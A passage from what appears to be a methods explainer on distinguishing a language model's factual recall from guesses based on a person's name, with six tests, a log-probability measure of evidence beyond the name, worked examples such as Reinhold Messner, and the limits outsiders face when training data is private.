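1. *Remove all other text.* If the model still answers "Italian" when the prompt contains only this sentence, no earlier text supplied the answer.
2. *Reword the question.* An answer that changes with the wording is probably a weak guess. A stable answer could be either recall or a confident guess from the name.
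3. *Change the name.* The researcher asks about other invented people, some with Italian-sounding names and some with names that suggest nothing. If "Italian" is just as likely for the other Italian-sounding names, there is no sign that the model knows anything about Bellandri. If it is also likely for the neutral names, the wording of the question favours it.
4. *Ask for something the name can't suggest.* For a real person, repeatedly giving the right birth date or the name of a teacher would make guessing very unlikely. For Bellandri, there is no right answer, so any specific answer is a hallucination.
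5. *Search the training text, if it is public.* If her name never appears, no document states her mother tongue. The researcher should also check other spellings and descriptions that don't use her name. If documents mention her but not her language, the model may have derived it from them.
6. *Train a model with and without the relevant documents.* If the answer survives without any document that states it but disappears without the documents that imply it, the model derived it.

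The third test can give a number. If $P$ is the probability of "Italian", the evidence beyond the name is

$$E = \log_2 P(\text{this person}) - \log_2 P(\text{similar invented names})$$

In a made-up example, a model might give "Italian" a probability of 0.80 for Bellandri and 0.78 for similar names. Then $E$ is only 0.04 bits, and the name explains almost all of the 0.80 probability. Reinhold Messner is Italian but has a German name. The model might give "Italian" a probability of 0.60 for him and 0.05 for invented people with German-sounding names. $E$ is then 3.6 bits, so the model must have some information about him beyond the origin of his name.

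The measure is much less useful when the name itself suggests the correct answer. A model that knows about Giuseppe Verdi might give "Italian" a probability of 0.99, but the probability is already 0.78 for the invented Italian names, a difference of only 0.34 bits. A low value of $E$ therefore doesn't show that the model lacks the fact. The name would still suggest the answer however the question was worded, so the researcher has to ask about a different attribute.

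Outsiders can't run the last two tests when a company keeps its training text private. A web search is a poor substitute, because it covers pages the company may have left out and misses books or licensed material it may have included. Features that respond to familiar names don't help much either, since they don't show which facts appeared with a name in the training text. An outsider could still show that a model knows more about Messner than his name suggests, but couldn't tell whether a training document said that he was Italian or the model worked it out from the town where he was born.
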